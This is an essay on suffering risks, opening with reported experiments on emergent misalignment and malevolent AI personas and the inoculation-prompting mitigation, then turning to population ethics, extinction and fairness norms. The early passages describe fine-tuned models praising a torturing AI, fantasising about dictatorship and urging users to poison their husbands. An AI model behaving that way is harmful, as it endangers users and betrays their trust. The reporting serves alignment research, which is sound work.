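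Later experiments, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research, used milder training data. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry. GPT-4.1 then produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 percent of the time after training on examples of unpopular tastes in music, architecture and similar subjects. According to the Financial Times' *How AI models can optimise for malice*, one badly trained chatbot, asked for an inspiring AI character from science fiction, chose AM, which tortures the last few humans.

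One possible explanation is that language models learn *personas*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines as collections of correlated tendencies. In human writing, a person who secretly puts security holes in someone else's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so training a model to insert such holes may strengthen the whole persona. If so, dark traits may well cluster in AI systems the way they do in people, as one reader of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggested. But researchers have not fully established how the behaviour spreads.

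None of these experiments shows that a model has a stable goal of making others suffer. An agent with such a goal would pursue it across many situations and give up other things for it. These models behaved inconsistently and sometimes acted well. Much of the evidence consists of their answers to questions, and a model that praises AM may only be imitating a villain. The 20 percent figure combines bad advice with talk of enslaving humans, so it does not measure spite or sadism. The experiments do show that developers can unintentionally produce a malicious character. A system that acted out such a character while controlling real resources could do great harm even if the character were unstable.

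### Inoculation prompting and research on malevolent personas

*Inoculation prompting* is a way to limit this spread. Developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing insecure code, to the training examples and leave it out when they test or use the model. Daniel Tan and colleagues found that models trained this way showed much less of the unwanted trait than models trained on the same data without the instruction, and that the method reduced emergent misalignment. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was removed.

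Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This would also explain why training on insecure code written for a security class did not cause emergent misalignment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that the method prevented both cheating on tasks and the wider misalignment that the cheating had caused.

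The method has side effects. A model may learn to show even the wanted behaviour mainly when the instruction is present. Rewording the instruction during training reduces this problem but brings back some of the unwanted trait. Prompts that resemble the instruction can also bring out the unwanted trait later. In 2026, Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that including clearly safe examples without the instruction in training reduced this effect to the level of a model trained on clean data. It was enough for 5 percent of the data to be clearly safe if those examples were repeated to fill a quarter of the training. But developers must still know which trait to ask for, and they might not think to inoculate against spite if it developed unnoticed in competitive games.

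In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed personas as one of three candidates for its main empirical research. By mid-2026 it had decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. The Center's earlier experiments had mainly measured traits that could lead to suffering through conflict. The persona agenda also covers AI that would create suffering without any conflict. Its goal is to find out how such motives arise and how to steer training away from them.

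The Center reasons that if developers fail to align an AI with human values, an indifferent AI would be much better than a malicious one. This is a good reason to study malice separately from other alignment failures, even if it is one of the less likely ones. But researchers can experiment only on present models, and the Center acknowledges that no particular path from these models to a catastrophe stands out as likely.

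## How much weight the prevention of extreme suffering deserves

Even if no single path to astronomical suffering stands out as likely, preventing it could still deserve priority. The case that Althaus and Gloor made in their 2016 paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk comes to five premises:

1. The future may be vast.
2. Terrible outcomes are not negligibly likely.
3. Suffering weighs heavily against happiness.
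4. People can do something now to make such outcomes less likely or less severe.
5. Few people are doing it.

Slightly reducing the chance of a vast amount of suffering can prevent more suffering on average than eliminating a much smaller amount. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that life continues much as it is now, on Earth alone, and a 10 percent chance that it spreads to a thousand planets with as much suffering on each. Abolishing all suffering in the Earth-only future would prevent an average of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 Earths' worth. Cutting the chance of the thousand-planet future from 10 to 9 percent would prevent an average of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 Earths' worth, a hundred times as much. But a thousand planets could also hold a thousand times the happiness, so scale alone is not a reason to prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness.

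### What an exchange rate implies

How people judge such futures depends on their normative exchange rates, like Anna's 1 and Ben's 1,000. If a future holds H units of happiness and S units of suffering, someone whose rate is r values it at H − rS and welcomes it when H/S is greater than r. Suppose a future has 50 units of expected happiness for each unit of expected suffering. Someone with a rate of 10 values it at 50 − 10 = 40 and welcomes it, while someone with a rate of 100 values it at 50 − 100 = −50 and considers it worse than no future at all.

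The rate also affects the priorities of people who welcome the future. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving. One project would raise that chance by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 × (50 − r). Another would not change that chance but would remove a tenth of the suffering that occurs if humanity survives, which is worth 0.8 × 0.1 × r = 0.08r.

| Exchange rate | Value of the survival project | Value of the suffering project |
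|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 100 | −0.50 | 8.00 |

The suffering project is better at any rate above about 5.6. Someone with a rate of 10 is glad that humanity may survive but, on these numbers, still has more reason to support the suffering project. The ranking depends heavily on what each project can achieve. If the suffering project removed only 1 percent of the suffering, it would be better only at rates above about 28.

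A ratio such as 50 to 1 also means little without a way to measure the two sides. In their estimates, Althaus and Gloor treat extreme happiness as about as good as extreme suffering is bad. A person who counts an hour of torture as ten units instead of one gives suffering extra weight before applying any exchange rate. Some people have no single rate. They might accept a minute of mild pain for three minutes of mild pleasure, but think that no amount of pleasure outweighs a day of torture.

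### How likely are terrible outcomes?

Each scenario for astronomical suffering sounds far-fetched, but there are many of them. If ten independent scenarios each had a 1 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurred would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. The Center on Long-Term Risk paper cites psychological research showing that people underestimate such combined probabilities, and sometimes even think it less likely that any of several events will happen than that a particular one of them will.

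However, the routes are not independent. A reckless race to build AI could make conflict, malicious systems and careless use of digital minds all more likely. If the ten routes always occurred together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be only 1 percent. But if each route adds its own suffering, the expected total is the same whether they occur together or separately.

A bigger problem is that the 1 percent figures are guesses. If the routes are independent, giving each a 0.1 percent chance makes the combined chance about 1 percent, while giving each 5 percent makes it about 40 percent. Anyone looking for terrible scenarios can also add to the list, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether the new entries should be given 1 percent or a millionth of that.

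Althaus and Gloor acknowledge that an indifferent AI might accidentally create happy minds as well as suffering ones. They reply that, because human values are complex, fewer arrangements of matter contain something we would value highly than contain strong suffering. For example, many people would not care much about a brain that formed by chance and felt a few seconds of bliss unconnected to any life. But this reply sets a higher standard for good things than for bad ones. A classical utilitarian, who counts pleasure and pain equally wherever they occur, would consider those seconds of bliss as good as equally intense seconds of agony are bad.

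Althaus and Gloor concede that expected happiness probably exceeds expected suffering, plausibly by a lot, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They add that the typical future may be much worse than the average, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a future with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and a 90 percent chance of one with 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering. Expected happiness is 100.9 and expected suffering is 1.9, a ratio of about 53 to 1, but there is a 90 percent chance that the future contains more suffering than happiness.

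Some prominent effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, privately put the ratio of expected good to expected bad in the future at 1,000,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor consider this far too high. If the worst futures are as bad as the best are good, and only a thousandth as likely, a simple comparison of these two extremes would limit the ratio to about 1,000 to 1. History does not provide the strong evidence needed to rule out the worst futures with much greater confidence. Technology has improved many human lives, but it has also made factory farming possible. Wishful thinking may add to the optimism, since imagining a good future is more pleasant than studying a dreadful one.

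The modest form of the likelihood premise is therefore plausible, and people have good reason not to dismiss terrible outcomes. But knowing that there are many routes to such outcomes isn't enough to judge whether the chance is nearer 10 percent or 0.1 percent.

### How people weigh happiness against suffering

Surveys can show how unusual it is to give suffering extra weight, but not how much weight it deserves. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, mostly Americans recruited online.

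In an experiment with 474 people, some participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some of its inhabitants always felt as if they were falling in love, and the others always felt as if someone were torturing them. Participants said what percentage had to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. Their average answer was about 75 percent, or three happy people for every unhappy one. Other participants imagined lives that mixed the two feelings and wanted people to be happy about 75 percent of the time.

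One explanation is that torture is more intense than falling in love. A later experiment with 278 people controlled for this by using mild experiences and asking participants to accept that the good and bad ones were equally intense. They read that someone who had an hour of each would call the whole experience neutral. The average answer fell to about 61 percent, or roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants chose 50 or 51, giving the two about equal weight. Others asked for considerably more happiness.

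Another experiment with 356 people varied the intensity on a scale from −100 to +100. The table compares their average answers with the percentage at which happiness and suffering would cancel out if they counted equally, with "extreme" meaning 100 and "mild" meaning 1.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average percentage of happy people required | Percentage at which the two cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
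| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72 | 50 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82 | 99 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65 | 50 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62 | 1 |

No single exchange rate between happiness and suffering fits these answers. Taken literally, the second row implies that suffering counts about a twentieth as much as happiness, while the last row implies that it counts about 160 times as much. Participants seem to have wanted a clear majority of happy people and adjusted the size of that majority only a little for intensity. The three-to-one figure is therefore better evidence of how people judge mixed populations than of how much happiness they think would outweigh extreme suffering.

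Questions about adding a single person produced a different result. In one experiment, 157 participants considered a world of a million people who were neither happy nor unhappy. They thought adding an extremely happy person would improve that world about as much as adding an extremely unhappy person would make it worse. A second experiment, with 369 participants, found the same symmetry for an empty world and for one with ten billion people. These answers conflict with the view that creating happy people is morally neutral.

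Caviola and colleagues also had 789 participants compare civilisations that differed tenfold in size, on a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 a strong preference for the larger one. When the civilisations were happy, the average rating was 5.12 for a choice between 1,000 and 10,000 people, but 3.71 for a choice between one billion and ten billion. When they were miserable, the rating fell from 3.04 to 2.32, so people objected more to extra misery when the numbers were large. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses this pattern to argue that ordinary views, on average, support giving priority to preventing futures with huge numbers of miserable beings.

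The data do not fully support that conclusion. Scores for civilisations of people who were neither happy nor unhappy also fell, from 4.65 to 3.48, so part of the change may reflect a dislike of enormous populations. Several participants mentioned overcrowding, although the instructions ruled it out. At every population size, scores for miserable civilisations were further from the neutral scores than those for happy civilisations were. But the gap between miserable and neutral civilisations shrank as populations grew, from 1.61 points to 1.16.

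The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two experts assess the study, and Reinstein summarised their comments. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, suggested asking what percentage of people would have to be unhappy for a world to be bad overall. If participants again said 75 percent, they would be treating happiness and suffering symmetrically and requiring a clear majority before calling a world good or bad. The other evaluator objected that an average of very different moral views may be nobody's view, and that the questions forced people to think in utilitarian terms. In one experiment, fewer than half the participants recognised that two populations had the same total happiness. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

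Participants' judgements could also be hard to defend. Many preferred a world with 1,000 people in extreme misery and another 1,000 in slightly milder misery to a world with only the first 1,000, apparently because the average was better. But when Caviola and colleagues asked about adding unhappy people in the abstract, participants said it was bad.

The experiments suggest that many people give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, though the framing of the question may explain part of this. They do not show that most people have rates like 100 to 1. If expected happiness is 50 times expected suffering, someone with a rate of 3 to 1 would welcome the future and would choose survival in the example of the two projects.

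### Arguments for giving suffering more weight

Philosophers have defended much stronger asymmetries. *Compassionate Principlism*, an article on medical ethics, quotes Karl Popper's view that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. It also cites a claim formulated by Derek Parfit, that pleasure cannot morally outweigh pain, especially someone else's pain.

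The part about different people has the most intuitive support. A runner may accept sore legs for the joy of finishing a marathon, but this does not entitle anyone to hurt a stranger to give the runner more joy. In a pilot study with 14 participants that Caviola and colleagues describe, everyone refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. The least pleasure that would have changed anyone's mind was 800 minutes. If the pleasure went instead to many people for one minute each, all but one participant said no number of people would be enough.

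But refusing to press the button does not show that the resulting world would be worse. People also refuse to push one person off a bridge to save five, even when they agree that one death is a better outcome than five. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people required more happiness when they imagined creating a population by pushing a button than when they only judged the population's value.

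Another argument is that the worst pains seem far stronger than the best pleasures. Few people would accept an hour of the worst torture in return for an hour of their greatest joy. However, this difference may exist because evolution limited pleasure more strictly than pain. An animal that could feel bliss at will might stop looking for food, but it would have little reason to inflict agony on itself. Future technology could remove that limit on pleasure. People with downside-focused views can reply that even perfect bliss would be less urgent than preventing extreme suffering, because the absence of bliss leaves nobody in distress. This is the central disagreement, and better measurements of the intensity of pleasure and pain would not settle it.

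### Is it good to prevent human extinction?

People who think the future will be good on balance have a simple reason to prevent extinction. If humanity dies out, nearly all the happiness that could exist never will. Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for a utilitarian of this kind, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonisation by more than ten million years. Extinction would probably also kill billions of people who want to live, which matters even to people who see no value in creating new lives.

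Taking a downside-focused view, Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few of these futures are utopias, many of the better ones combine great happiness with some serious suffering, and the worst contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Buying more tickets makes all of them more likely. Someone who thinks it takes a great deal of happiness to outweigh extreme suffering would rather improve the possible futures than buy more tickets. Critics object that such a person should want to destroy the world, but a ranking of outcomes does not settle what anyone may do to bring them about.

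Someone who cares only about suffering may still be unable to tell whether preventing a particular catastrophe would reduce it. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who might rebuild and later reach space. Suppose our present civilisation has a 10 percent chance of causing astronomical suffering, and survivors of a war would have a 90 percent chance of rebuilding to the same level. If the rebuilt civilisation were crueller or more warlike and had a 12 percent chance of causing such suffering, the overall chance after a war would be 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 percent, so preventing the war would reduce the risk. If its chance were 11 percent, the overall chance would be 9.9 percent, and preventing the war would slightly increase the risk. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely enough to tell which case is true. Disaster shelters look worse on this view, because they mainly affect whether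 anyone survives to rebuild.

Extinction caused by AI differs from other kinds because an AI that killed everyone might go on to colonise space and create suffering minds as tools. Preventing it could therefore reduce suffering as well as save humanity, though this depends on what kind of AI is built instead.

Defenders of survival also appeal to *option value*: if humanity survives, wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space, and extinction would take that choice away. This argument has some merit, since later generations may discover moral or scientific facts that change the answer. But if careful and compassionate people control the future, they will probably avoid the worst outcomes. The danger lies mainly in futures where such people lose control and can no longer make that choice.

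Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, reaches a similar conclusion without an exchange rate. He starts from the ethics of risk, where it matters who decides on a risk, who bears it, who benefits and whether those at risk have agreed. In his example, someone drives an injured person to hospital fast, which puts pedestrians in slightly more danger. This seems right if it saves the passenger from chronic pain, but it would be wrong to drive that way only to make someone's pleasure more intense. He calls a benefit *pure* if it does not reduce anything bad, and he thinks risking great harm to others for a pure benefit is especially hard to justify.

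Filling space with happy beings has most of the features that worry Knutsson. The possible harm is extreme, the people who would suffer cannot consent, and others would benefit. Those who would live happily in a good future are probably not the same individuals who would suffer in a bad one, so the victims would not have had a chance at happiness. Knutsson also doubts that positive value exists, and he sees nothing bad about a planet that stays lifeless, but he does not base his analysis on this doubt.

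He then separates what is bad about extinction into parts. The deaths and pain of existing people matter as they would in any other mass killing, and ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die. He thinks the missing happiness of future people is not a disaster. He concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least do not increase it. Preventing great wars would be one such way.

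The consent argument, if applied strictly, counts against ordinary parenthood as well as settling galaxies, because every child faces some risk of terrible suffering without having agreed to it. Knutsson partly accepts this, noting that not creating someone is an exceptionally effective way to spare them personal disasters. Many people will conclude that a good enough chance of a happy life can justify the risk to a child. They can still accept his point that scale and severity matter, and that founders of a space civilisation owe more precautions than parents do.

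Knutsson's rule is also hard to apply to a measure that would save billions of people now but slightly raise the chance of astronomical suffering later, because those billions have not agreed to die either. Knutsson suggests that failing to prevent a harm may count less than imposing one, but he does not rely on this. For someone who gives great weight to existing people, the case for preventing extinction does not depend on whether the distant future will be happy.

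### Can anyone do something about it, and who is trying?

Althaus and Gloor argue that preventing the worst may be easier than achieving the best. Creating vast happiness without vast suffering requires reaching one of a small set of possible futures, while preventing disaster only requires avoiding certain ones. But people still need to know whether their actions raise or lower the risk. Suppose a project has a 55 percent chance of lowering a risk by some amount and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it lowers the risk by only a tenth of that amount.

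In its fundraising review for 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk warned that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences and that its own projects might make things worse. Its plans from February 2025 include research on when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks, which was still an open question after nearly a decade of work on the subject. The design of advanced AI systems may be the most promising place to act, because a system that keeps its goals could carry the effects of present choices far into the future.

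In 2016, the Center on Long-Term Risk described itself as the only organisation whose main focus was reducing s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering now works on them too, but the field is still tiny. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimated in 2026, when announcing a course on safe Pareto improvements, that only about 2.5 full-time staff were working on that subject. In December 2025, it was trying to raise $400,000 to reach its target budget for 2026. It planned to spend the money on computing and a handful of new staff, including one to three researchers to run experiments on AI personas and one to study which interventions are robust.

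These figures leave out people who reduce the same dangers for other reasons, such as diplomats who prevent wars and engineers who make AI systems safer. A field may also be small because few people see a way to make progress in it. Still, early work often achieves more per person than later work. If progress grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, doubling a field from 2.5 people to 5 would achieve as much as doubling one from 250 to 500. Adding a few researchers is therefore much easier to justify than diverting most of the money and talent now devoted to humanity's survival, and doesn't require an exchange rate anywhere near 100 to 1.

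## Whether ethics needs norms of fairness as well as a view of the best outcome

Suppose Anna's and Ben's groups have made a deal. Ben's group has stopped campaigning against space settlement, and Anna's group has accepted strict safeguards against suffering. Ben works on the ships' software and finds that he could disable the whole fleet without anyone ever learning why it failed. At his exchange rate of 1,000, he thinks the settlements would be worse than no settlements, even with the safeguards. He has considered everything that might follow from the sabotage, and it would bring about the best outcome by his own axiology. Does he have any moral reason, apart from the outcome, not to do it?

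A further reason in this sense would be something Ben owes to Anna even if he has made no mistake about the outcome. Fear that the plan would backfire does not count, because Ben has already included that risk in his estimate of the outcome. Doubt about his exchange rate does not count either, because it would give him a reason to revise his axiology.

### Cooperation as a means to the best outcome

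Many consequentialists would say that Ben has no such reason. On their view, honesty and respect for agreements matter only because they usually lead to better outcomes. But as Knutsson (2019) notes in *The world destruction argument*, people who want only to reduce suffering still have strong tactical reasons to compromise, as do people who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Accommodating others improves their chances of achieving at least their most important goals.

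Such reasons weaken as discovery becomes less likely. Suppose undiscovered sabotage is worth 100 to Ben, while discovery would lose him 1,000 because Anna's group would abandon the safeguards. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, sabotage is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120 on average, so he should keep the deal. If the chance is 5 percent, it is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so he should break it. Sabotage is worth more than keeping the deal whenever the chance of discovery is below about 9 percent. If nobody can discover the sabotage, Ben has no reason on this view to keep the deal.

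Indirect utilitarians reply that Ben should not calculate case by case. People often get better results by training themselves to follow firm rules, partly because others can sense who is willing to betray them. If Ben had trained himself well, he would leave the ships alone. But Knutsson points out that such habits do not change what makes an act right. The sabotage would still be the right act, even if Ben could not bring himself to do it. The best habits also differ between people, and for a president or dictator who might decide the fate of billions, they could include a readiness to break the rules when enough is at stake.

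The AI researcher Richard Ngo treats principles of cooperation as tools for achieving what he values, but he wants them to be strong. He also values existing people's ability to achieve their own goals, so harm to Anna's project would make the outcome somewhat worse in his view. He argues for strong principles partly because people deal with one another repeatedly. He also draws on decision theories in which an agent considers how its choice is linked to the choices of others who reason the same way. If Ben's sabotage means that people like him elsewhere will also betray their partners, he may lose by it even if nobody finds out. The instrumental case against betrayal therefore covers some secret betrayals, but Anna's protection then depends on how many others reason like Ben and what they could do to him.

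### Gloor's account of value

Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote the 2016 paper that defined s-risks, thinks that Ben does have a further reason. Philosophers usually ask first what is valuable in itself, and only then whether rights or duties add anything. Gloor thinks this order favours certain answers. He denies that there is an *objective axiology*, meaning a true theory of what is good independently of anyone's interests or goals, but he accepts that people have axiologies of their own.

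Gloor replaces it with *conditional value*, the view that something is good when it stands in the right relation to someone's interests or goals. He takes the idea from Frick's *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). An earlier version of the argument appears in Frick's dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014).

Frick argues against the view that well-being is something to promote, so that the more of it exists, the better. On that view, creating a new happy person can be just as good as making an existing person happier. Frick replies that other values do not work this way. Justice matters, for example, but nobody should create people merely so that they can treat one another justly.

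Frick's closest parallel to creating people is making promises. If we make a promise, we must keep it. We can follow this rule by keeping a promise or by never making one, so it gives us no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them, but it does give us a reason not to make promises we cannot keep. Similarly, if we create someone, we must make sure their life goes well. This gives us no reason to create a happy person, but a strong reason not to create a miserable one. In Frick's view, well-being matters because people matter, and philosophers who treat people as containers for well-being have this backwards.

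Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise this account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, but judge it more plausible than earlier ones. Another critic objects in *Against Conditional Beneficence* that Frick's contrast between reasons concerning states of the world and reasons concerning people conflates two distinctions. The argument does seem to have a gap, since Anna could agree that happiness matters for people's own sake and still want to create happy people for *their* sake.

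Gloor's other main source is Heyd's *Genethics* (1992), which begins with the biblical God looking at his creation and finding it "very good". This could mean good for God, good for the humans he has made, or good from no one's point of view. Heyd rejects the last reading because he thinks nothing can have value unless it is valuable to someone. He concludes that creating people lies outside ethics, except for its effects on those who make the decision, and admits that this is a fairly radical view. Gloor agrees that value always depends on someone's point of view. Unlike Heyd, he gives possible people a point of view by asking what they would say about their lives if they came to exist.

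### Minimal and ambitious morality

If value depends on interests and goals, so does ethics. This gives fairly clear guidance when people already exist and know what they want. *Minimal morality* is the duty to respect their interests and goals, whatever one's own goals are. Gloor sums it up as "don't be a jerk". It may include helping others when that is easy, but it requires so little that someone whose life goal is to raise a family can easily follow it. It resembles a contract, but it still applies when others have nothing to offer in return.

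Minimal morality allows any of several options when goals are not fixed, as when someone has not settled what they want, or when a decision will determine how many beings exist and what they care about. People who want to do as much good as they can will find this unsatisfying. For them, Gloor includes *ambitious morality*, the project of doing the most altruistic thing.

Gloor thinks ambitious morality has several defensible versions, much as athletic fitness does. A sprinter, a marathon runner and someone who exercises to protect their heart are all fit in different ways, and no further fact about fitness settles which of them is the fittest. A person who wants to be fit can still choose one kind and train hard for it, and the choice is not arbitrary if it reflects what drew them to fitness. The table shows Gloor's three main versions of ambitious morality, applied to an empty galaxy that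 people could settle.

| Version | Whom it mainly tries to help | View of settling the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | People who exist now or will exist anyway | Depends on what those people want |
| Totalist | Possible people who would be glad to exist | In favour, if enough lives would be happy |
| Anti-natalist | Possible people who would not mind never existing but would mind a bad life | Against, if some lives might be bad |

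Gloor imagines a court in which possible people address their potential creators. A *complaint* is an objection that anyone who cares about fairness has to answer, even if they have no wish to help. For example, someone might object that their creators knew they would wish they had never been born, or gave them a poor life when a better one would have been easy to provide. An *appeal* is a request to someone who already wants to help. One possible person might ask for the best chance of coming into existence, even at some risk of a bad life. Another might ask for the smallest possible chance of a bad life, even if that meant never existing. Nobody can fully grant both appeals, so altruists have to choose, and Anna and Ben choose differently.

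Gloor does not think their choices entitle them to override each other. People develop an ambitious morality because minimal morality leaves questions open, which is no reason to think minimal morality is wrong. Anna already exists and has a clear goal, so when Ben forces his ideal on her, he is misapplying altruism. Gloor says the same about putting people into a machine that simulates a blissful life against their will. In his example of legitimate disagreement, one woman campaigns against having children while another campaigns for creating more happy people, and both stay within the limits of a civil society. Ben may therefore argue against the settlements but not sabotage the ships. Doing it secretly would make no difference, because it would still wreck Anna's project.

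This is the weakest step in the argument. If no axiology is objectively true, Ben cannot claim that his is, but he may not need to, because he could say that he cares more about preventing torture than about not being a jerk. Gloor says that minimal morality has its own authority, but he concedes that its exact nature and justification could be clearer.

### Scanlon's contractualism

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers such a justification. In his theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. We test a principle by comparing the strongest objection any one person has to it with the strongest objection someone else would have to the alternatives.

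Parfit discusses one of Scanlon's examples in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and to save him from an hour of severe pain, the station would have to interrupt a football match that many people are enjoying. A utilitarian who adds up the viewers' pleasure would leave Jones in pain if the audience was large enough. On Scanlon's view, no viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's, and the viewers cannot combine their small objections into a large one.

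People can also object to how a principle treats them, apart from how much it hurts them. Suppose a lawn will survive as long as nine people in ten keep off it. A rule that let only a privileged racial group walk on it would not harm the grass. Everyone else could still reject the rule as disrespectful, even if the only alternative was to let nobody walk there.

Anna could reasonably reject a principle that lets people secretly break agreements when their own axiology favours it, since anyone with a different view of the best outcome could then disrupt her plans. Ben would have the same objection if she used it against him. Neither objection depends on the chance of discovery. This separates Scanlon's view from an older tradition, going back to Hobbes, in which self-interested people accept moral rules for mutual advantage and want to justify themselves to others only to win their cooperation.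 For Scanlon, the wish to act in ways one could justify to others is part of being a moral agent, and keeping a breach perfectly secret does not satisfy that wish. Hieronymi, in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, considers this account of moral motivation an underrated part of the theory's appeal.

Ben could answer on behalf of the settlements' future victims, since Scanlon thinks that future people have moral claims on us too. A victim's objection to being tortured is far stronger than Anna's objection to losing her project. This is a good argument for imposing strict duties on Anna, and perhaps for forbidding a reckless settlement altogether. It is a much weaker argument for a principle that would let everyone enforce those duties by secret sabotage, on their own judgement and after agreeing to safeguards.

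### Would someone who wants only to minimise suffering have to end a happy world?

Negative utilitarianism, in its simplest form, is the view that an act is right only if no other available act would lead to less suffering. According to the *world destruction argument*, this implies that someone who could kill everyone should do so. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem for his own moral view in 1955, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. The argument is especially forceful when the world is a paradise where the only suffering is an occasional pinprick. Killing everyone instantly and painlessly would prevent even that suffering, so the theory implies that it would be right to kill them and wrong to spare them.

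A negative utilitarian who sees cooperation only as a means can reply that no real attempt would be certain to succeed. Knutsson gives several reasons. Wild animals might take the place of humans and suffer more, or sentient life might evolve again. Killing everyone would be extremely hard, and a later civilisation or an AI might cause more suffering than humanity would have. These are good practical reasons, but they do not answer the objection, because in the imagined paradise the plan is certain to succeed.

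Another response is to change the view of what makes an outcome good or bad. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to avoid a duty to end all sentient life by replacing the aim of minimising suffering with one based on needs, including the need for autonomy. Killing people who want to live then counts as bad in itself. But if the only aim is to minimise unmet needs, a defender still has to explain why the unmet needs of all later generations could never justify ending billions of lives now.

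Norms of fairness answer the objection more directly. Any inhabitant of the paradise could reject a principle that lets others kill them to spare someone a pinprick. Gloor holds that killing people against their will violates minimal morality, whatever the killer's axiology. Ben can therefore believe that an empty world would have been better and still deny that anyone may kill the people in this one. Gloor treats *creating* a new paradise that contains a pinprick as a separate question, because ambitious moralities could disagree about it. He adds that if existing people want such a paradise, minimal morality arguably requires creating it.

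A harder version is a problem for Scanlon's view. In it, one inhabitant is in permanent agony that will end only if everyone dies. If permanent agony is worse than death, the victim's objection to letting the world continue is stronger than any other person's objection to dying. Strictly comparing objections one person at a time might then favour killing billions. Scanlon lets numbers count when the burdens are of similar size, which may avoid this result, but not if the agony is far worse than death.

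Parfit thought Scanlon should drop the restriction to individual people's objections. He imagined a doctor treating Jack and a million others, who will all die at 30 without treatment. The doctor can give Jack alone forty more years, or give Jack and everyone else five more years each. Jack would lose 35 years under the second plan, while each of the others would lose only five under the first, so a one-by-one comparison favours Jack. Parfit thought it clearly false that the doctor should choose the first plan, because the second would provide a far larger total benefit, about five million years, and share it more fairly. A theory that ignored numbers would also struggle to explain why astronomical suffering is worse than the suffering of one person.

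### The mirror case

Traditional utilitarianism, which gives equal weight to happiness and suffering, has a similar problem. Suppose our world contains 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, a balance of 90. Someone could kill everyone and create a new population with 1,000 units of happiness and 900 of suffering, a balance of 100. A traditional utilitarian would have to approve, while a negative utilitarian would object because the new world would contain ninety times as much suffering.

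Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that such replacement arguments had led many philosophers to reject total utilitarianism. Knutsson finds that they have barely mentioned the problem since, though they still cite the world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism. He argues that arguments of this kind count at least as strongly against the traditional view, because killing to prevent something worse is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing, and killing to create extra happiness lacks that justification. His examples of killing to prevent something worse are a vet putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting someone about to commit murder.

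Part of this comparison rests on Knutsson's own view of what has value. He gives no weight to positive well-being, and writes that he has never detected in himself an experience better than neutral. Someone who thinks happiness matters greatly may see its absence as a serious loss and find the two kinds of killing equally bad. But Knutsson's case does show that the problem does not come from the weight a theory gives to suffering, because killing everyone would be right under some conditions on any theory where only the outcome matters.

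Contractualism and minimal morality both forbid killing the present population to make room for another. They differ more when nobody has to die. Suppose Anna's group could fill an empty galaxy with new beings whose lives together contained the same 1,000 units of happiness and 900 of suffering, with the suffering concentrated in a tormented minority. A traditional utilitarian would approve if no better option was available. Under contractualism, the victims could reject a principle that allowed others to give them tormented lives so that different people could be happy. In a 2025 paper, Knutsson similarly compares accepting severe suffering for grander aims, such as the flourishing of a whole civilisation, with accepting the misery and death of innocent people for national glory.

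Gloor's view is less clear. He says that minds that regret being born have a complaint, but that their creators have an excuse if they acted on a defensible conception of what is best for possible people, and he counts totalism as one. Anna could therefore say that she had granted the appeals of the happy majority. As it stands, minimal morality protects an existing world from Ben better than it protects future victims from Anna. Gloor could deny creators this excuse when the lives they create contain extreme suffering, but he would then have to reject the strictest forms of totalism, on which enough happiness can justify any amount of suffering.

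### Vague norms and people who would not otherwise exist

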